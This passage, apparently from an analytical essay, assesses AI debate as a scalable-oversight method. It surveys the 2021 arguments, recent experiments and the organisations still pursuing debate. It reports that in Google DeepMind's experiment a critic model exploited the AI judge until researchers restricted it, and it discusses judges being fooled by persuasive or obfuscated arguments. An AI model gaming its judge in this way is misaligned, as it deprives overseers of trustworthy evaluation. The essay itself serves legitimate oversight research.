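By Lakatos's standard, no rival has overtaken debate on the tasks debate was designed for. The prompted critic is the most important rival to follow, because it would match debate's practical successes without a contest between debaters.

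### A critic for the critic

A method that Li and colleagues describe as debate-like has already helped to train a strong mathematical model, DeepSeekMath-V2. Its developers, Shao and colleagues (2025), used one model to find faults in proofs and another to check whether those faults were real.

Shao's method resembles debate. The 2018 debate proposal included chains of criticism, and Shao's second critic checks for false objections, a check that Google DeepMind's main experiment lacked. But Shao's critic first learned by matching grades that human experts had given to proofs, and it was not rewarded for defeating the proof's author. This kind of training could work even if lying were easier than refuting a lie, provided the grades were good.

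Debate therefore deserves little credit for the result. The result supports using critics in training, which many people would have tried without any theory of debate. Supporters would have a stronger case if Shao's team had taken the design from debate, or if someone showed that rewarding the critic for winning worked better than rewarding it for being accurate.

### What people expected in 2021

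Arguments about whether debate deserved so much attention began before most of the experiments. In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Richard Ngo (2021) called debate probably the most exciting direction in AI safety. He had once thought it impractical because debates between people are a poor guide to truth, but the 2018 paper's comparison with Go changed his mind. He also liked that debate was specific enough to test and that its adversarial framing encouraged people to look for flaws.

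Barnes and Christiano had just published their work on the problem of obfuscated arguments, but Ngo wasn't too discouraged, because the physics questions in their debates sometimes confused people with doctorates in the subject and the debaters couldn't settle anything by making a prediction and testing it. He pointed out that people had debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they added experiments. His suggestion that debate would benefit from testable predictions has held up fairly well. Some of the most useful critiques in the 2026 experiments named an input on which a program would fail, which somebody can test.

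Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, replied that people's ability to recognise good arguments had developed against other human persuaders, and that a much stronger search for persuasive sentences would break it. He gave a model in which a score is the sum of true value and error, both normally distributed around zero, with the error having ten times the variance. An item that scores 11 then has an expected true value of 1 and an expected error of 10. Ngo agreed that debate would fail at some point, but hoped it would first let people reliably judge more complex arguments for long enough to find a better method.

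Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected to the comparison with Go. Go has known scoring rules that no move can change. In an argument, the judge's reactions are effectively the rules, and a clever debater will look for cases where those reactions are wrong. Steiner argued that if people have to correct the judge's flaws first, the main problem is solved by that correction rather than by debate.

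Google DeepMind's experiment partly supports each of them. The judge did fail under training, as Yudkowsky expected, though it was a model and not a person. Adding a critic delayed the failure, roughly as Ngo hoped. But the critic also exploited the judge until the researchers limited its words, a fix that looks a lot like Steiner's.

### Who works on debate now

In 2023 a group of researchers at New York University and Anthropic had debate as their main approach to scalable oversight. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described their plan for judges to stay undecided unless one side had made a fully satisfactory case, so that people could trust the verdicts judges did reach. After months of practice with skilled human debaters, judges were still confidently wrong on about 6 or 7% of questions. The group's 2023 and 2024 experiments were among the most influential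 in the field, but the largest training experiment of 2026 came from Google DeepMind.

Some researchers have moved on from debate. Beth Barnes stopped working on it after finding obfuscated arguments. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 human experiment, was still optimistic about debate in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, but he had become more interested in what it would leave unsolved. A judge can assess whether a model followed an instruction, but may not know what the person who gave it wanted. People can also be mistaken about what they want. Michael thought debate couldn't solve either problem, and proposed research on helping people work out their own preferences.

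The UK government's effort has changed the most. When Buhl and colleagues published their safety case in 2025, they wrote that AISI's new alignment team aimed to "dramatically scale up" research on debate. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for the whole alignment field. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the programme's first grants and put total funding at £27 million.

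In June 2026, several members of that team left to start a nonprofit, now called Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, which studies the theory of how neural networks learn. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the organisation's first name, Sequent. Its founders include Jacob Pfau and Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist. Irving says he left the institute for family reasons, so his departure is not evidence for or against debate.

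In the new organisation's plans, debate is now one method within one of several research areas, alongside learning theory, the foundations of rational agency, and "personas", the clusters of related character traits that models pick up from human writing. Irving's best guess is that some combination of personas, learning theory and scalable oversight will succeed. He says that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution, a more cautious view than the titles of the recent theory papers suggest. He also says, without giving figures, that models become less accurate after a couple of turns of back-and-forth argument, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. If he is right, extra rounds may have failed to help in most experiments because today's models are weak debaters, and longer debates should start to help as models improve.

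Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires (2026) reported the announcement in July. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant the funder's largest for AI safety. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The grant shows confidence in the founders and in a broad set of bets, so it should not be counted as $160 million for debate or as evidence that debate works.

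Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan to continue, with more work on tasks that have no clear right answer and on stopping critics from hacking the judge. Arcadia Alignment describes its experiment as the first in a series. Academic theorists in Texas and California contributed to the October 2026 protocol. Debate has therefore kept a committed group of researchers, even as its leading inventor has spread his effort more widely. This division of effort is sensible for a method that, in Laudan's terms, is worth pursuing but not yet accepting.

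### When they would stop

Resolution gives the clearest condition for failure, calling a method like debate "useless" if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. This is a serious concession, because no theorem about equilibria can then show on its own that debate is useful. But Resolution doesn't say how many failed training runs would show that training can't reach them, so a supporter could always ask to try one more algorithm.

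Bowman named two findings that would seriously damage the case for debate. One is that even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, in which case the kind of debate he was testing can't help. The other is that human judges have blind spots that no amount of training removes, which could undermine the whole approach. He thought there was little good evidence on how common such blind spots are, because the question falls between established scientific fields. Blind spots are easier to study directly than a general complaint that judges are too weak, because researchers can train people on a type of question and see whether their errors persist.

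Arcadia Alignment begins with checkable tasks, reasoning that if debate training can't help there, it almost certainly won't help on vaguer ones. The team also treat improvement under selection as necessary, though not sufficient, for a protocol to work in real training. These are useful early tests because they can rule out a protocol with little effort. The team would consider their research successful if they could say with confidence when debate training is needed and when letting a model think for longer is enough.

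Michael's condition is harder to use. He expected that debate could compete only after the kind of investment in human feedback that companies already make in ordinary training, and he admitted that this was hard to test in advance. He may be right, but his condition lets anyone blame a failure on too small a budget. Google DeepMind's later experiment weakens that excuse a little, because debate showed a benefit there without any human feedback on the debates.

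None of these conditions has a date, but Irving's forecast implies one. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he allows that it could take ten.
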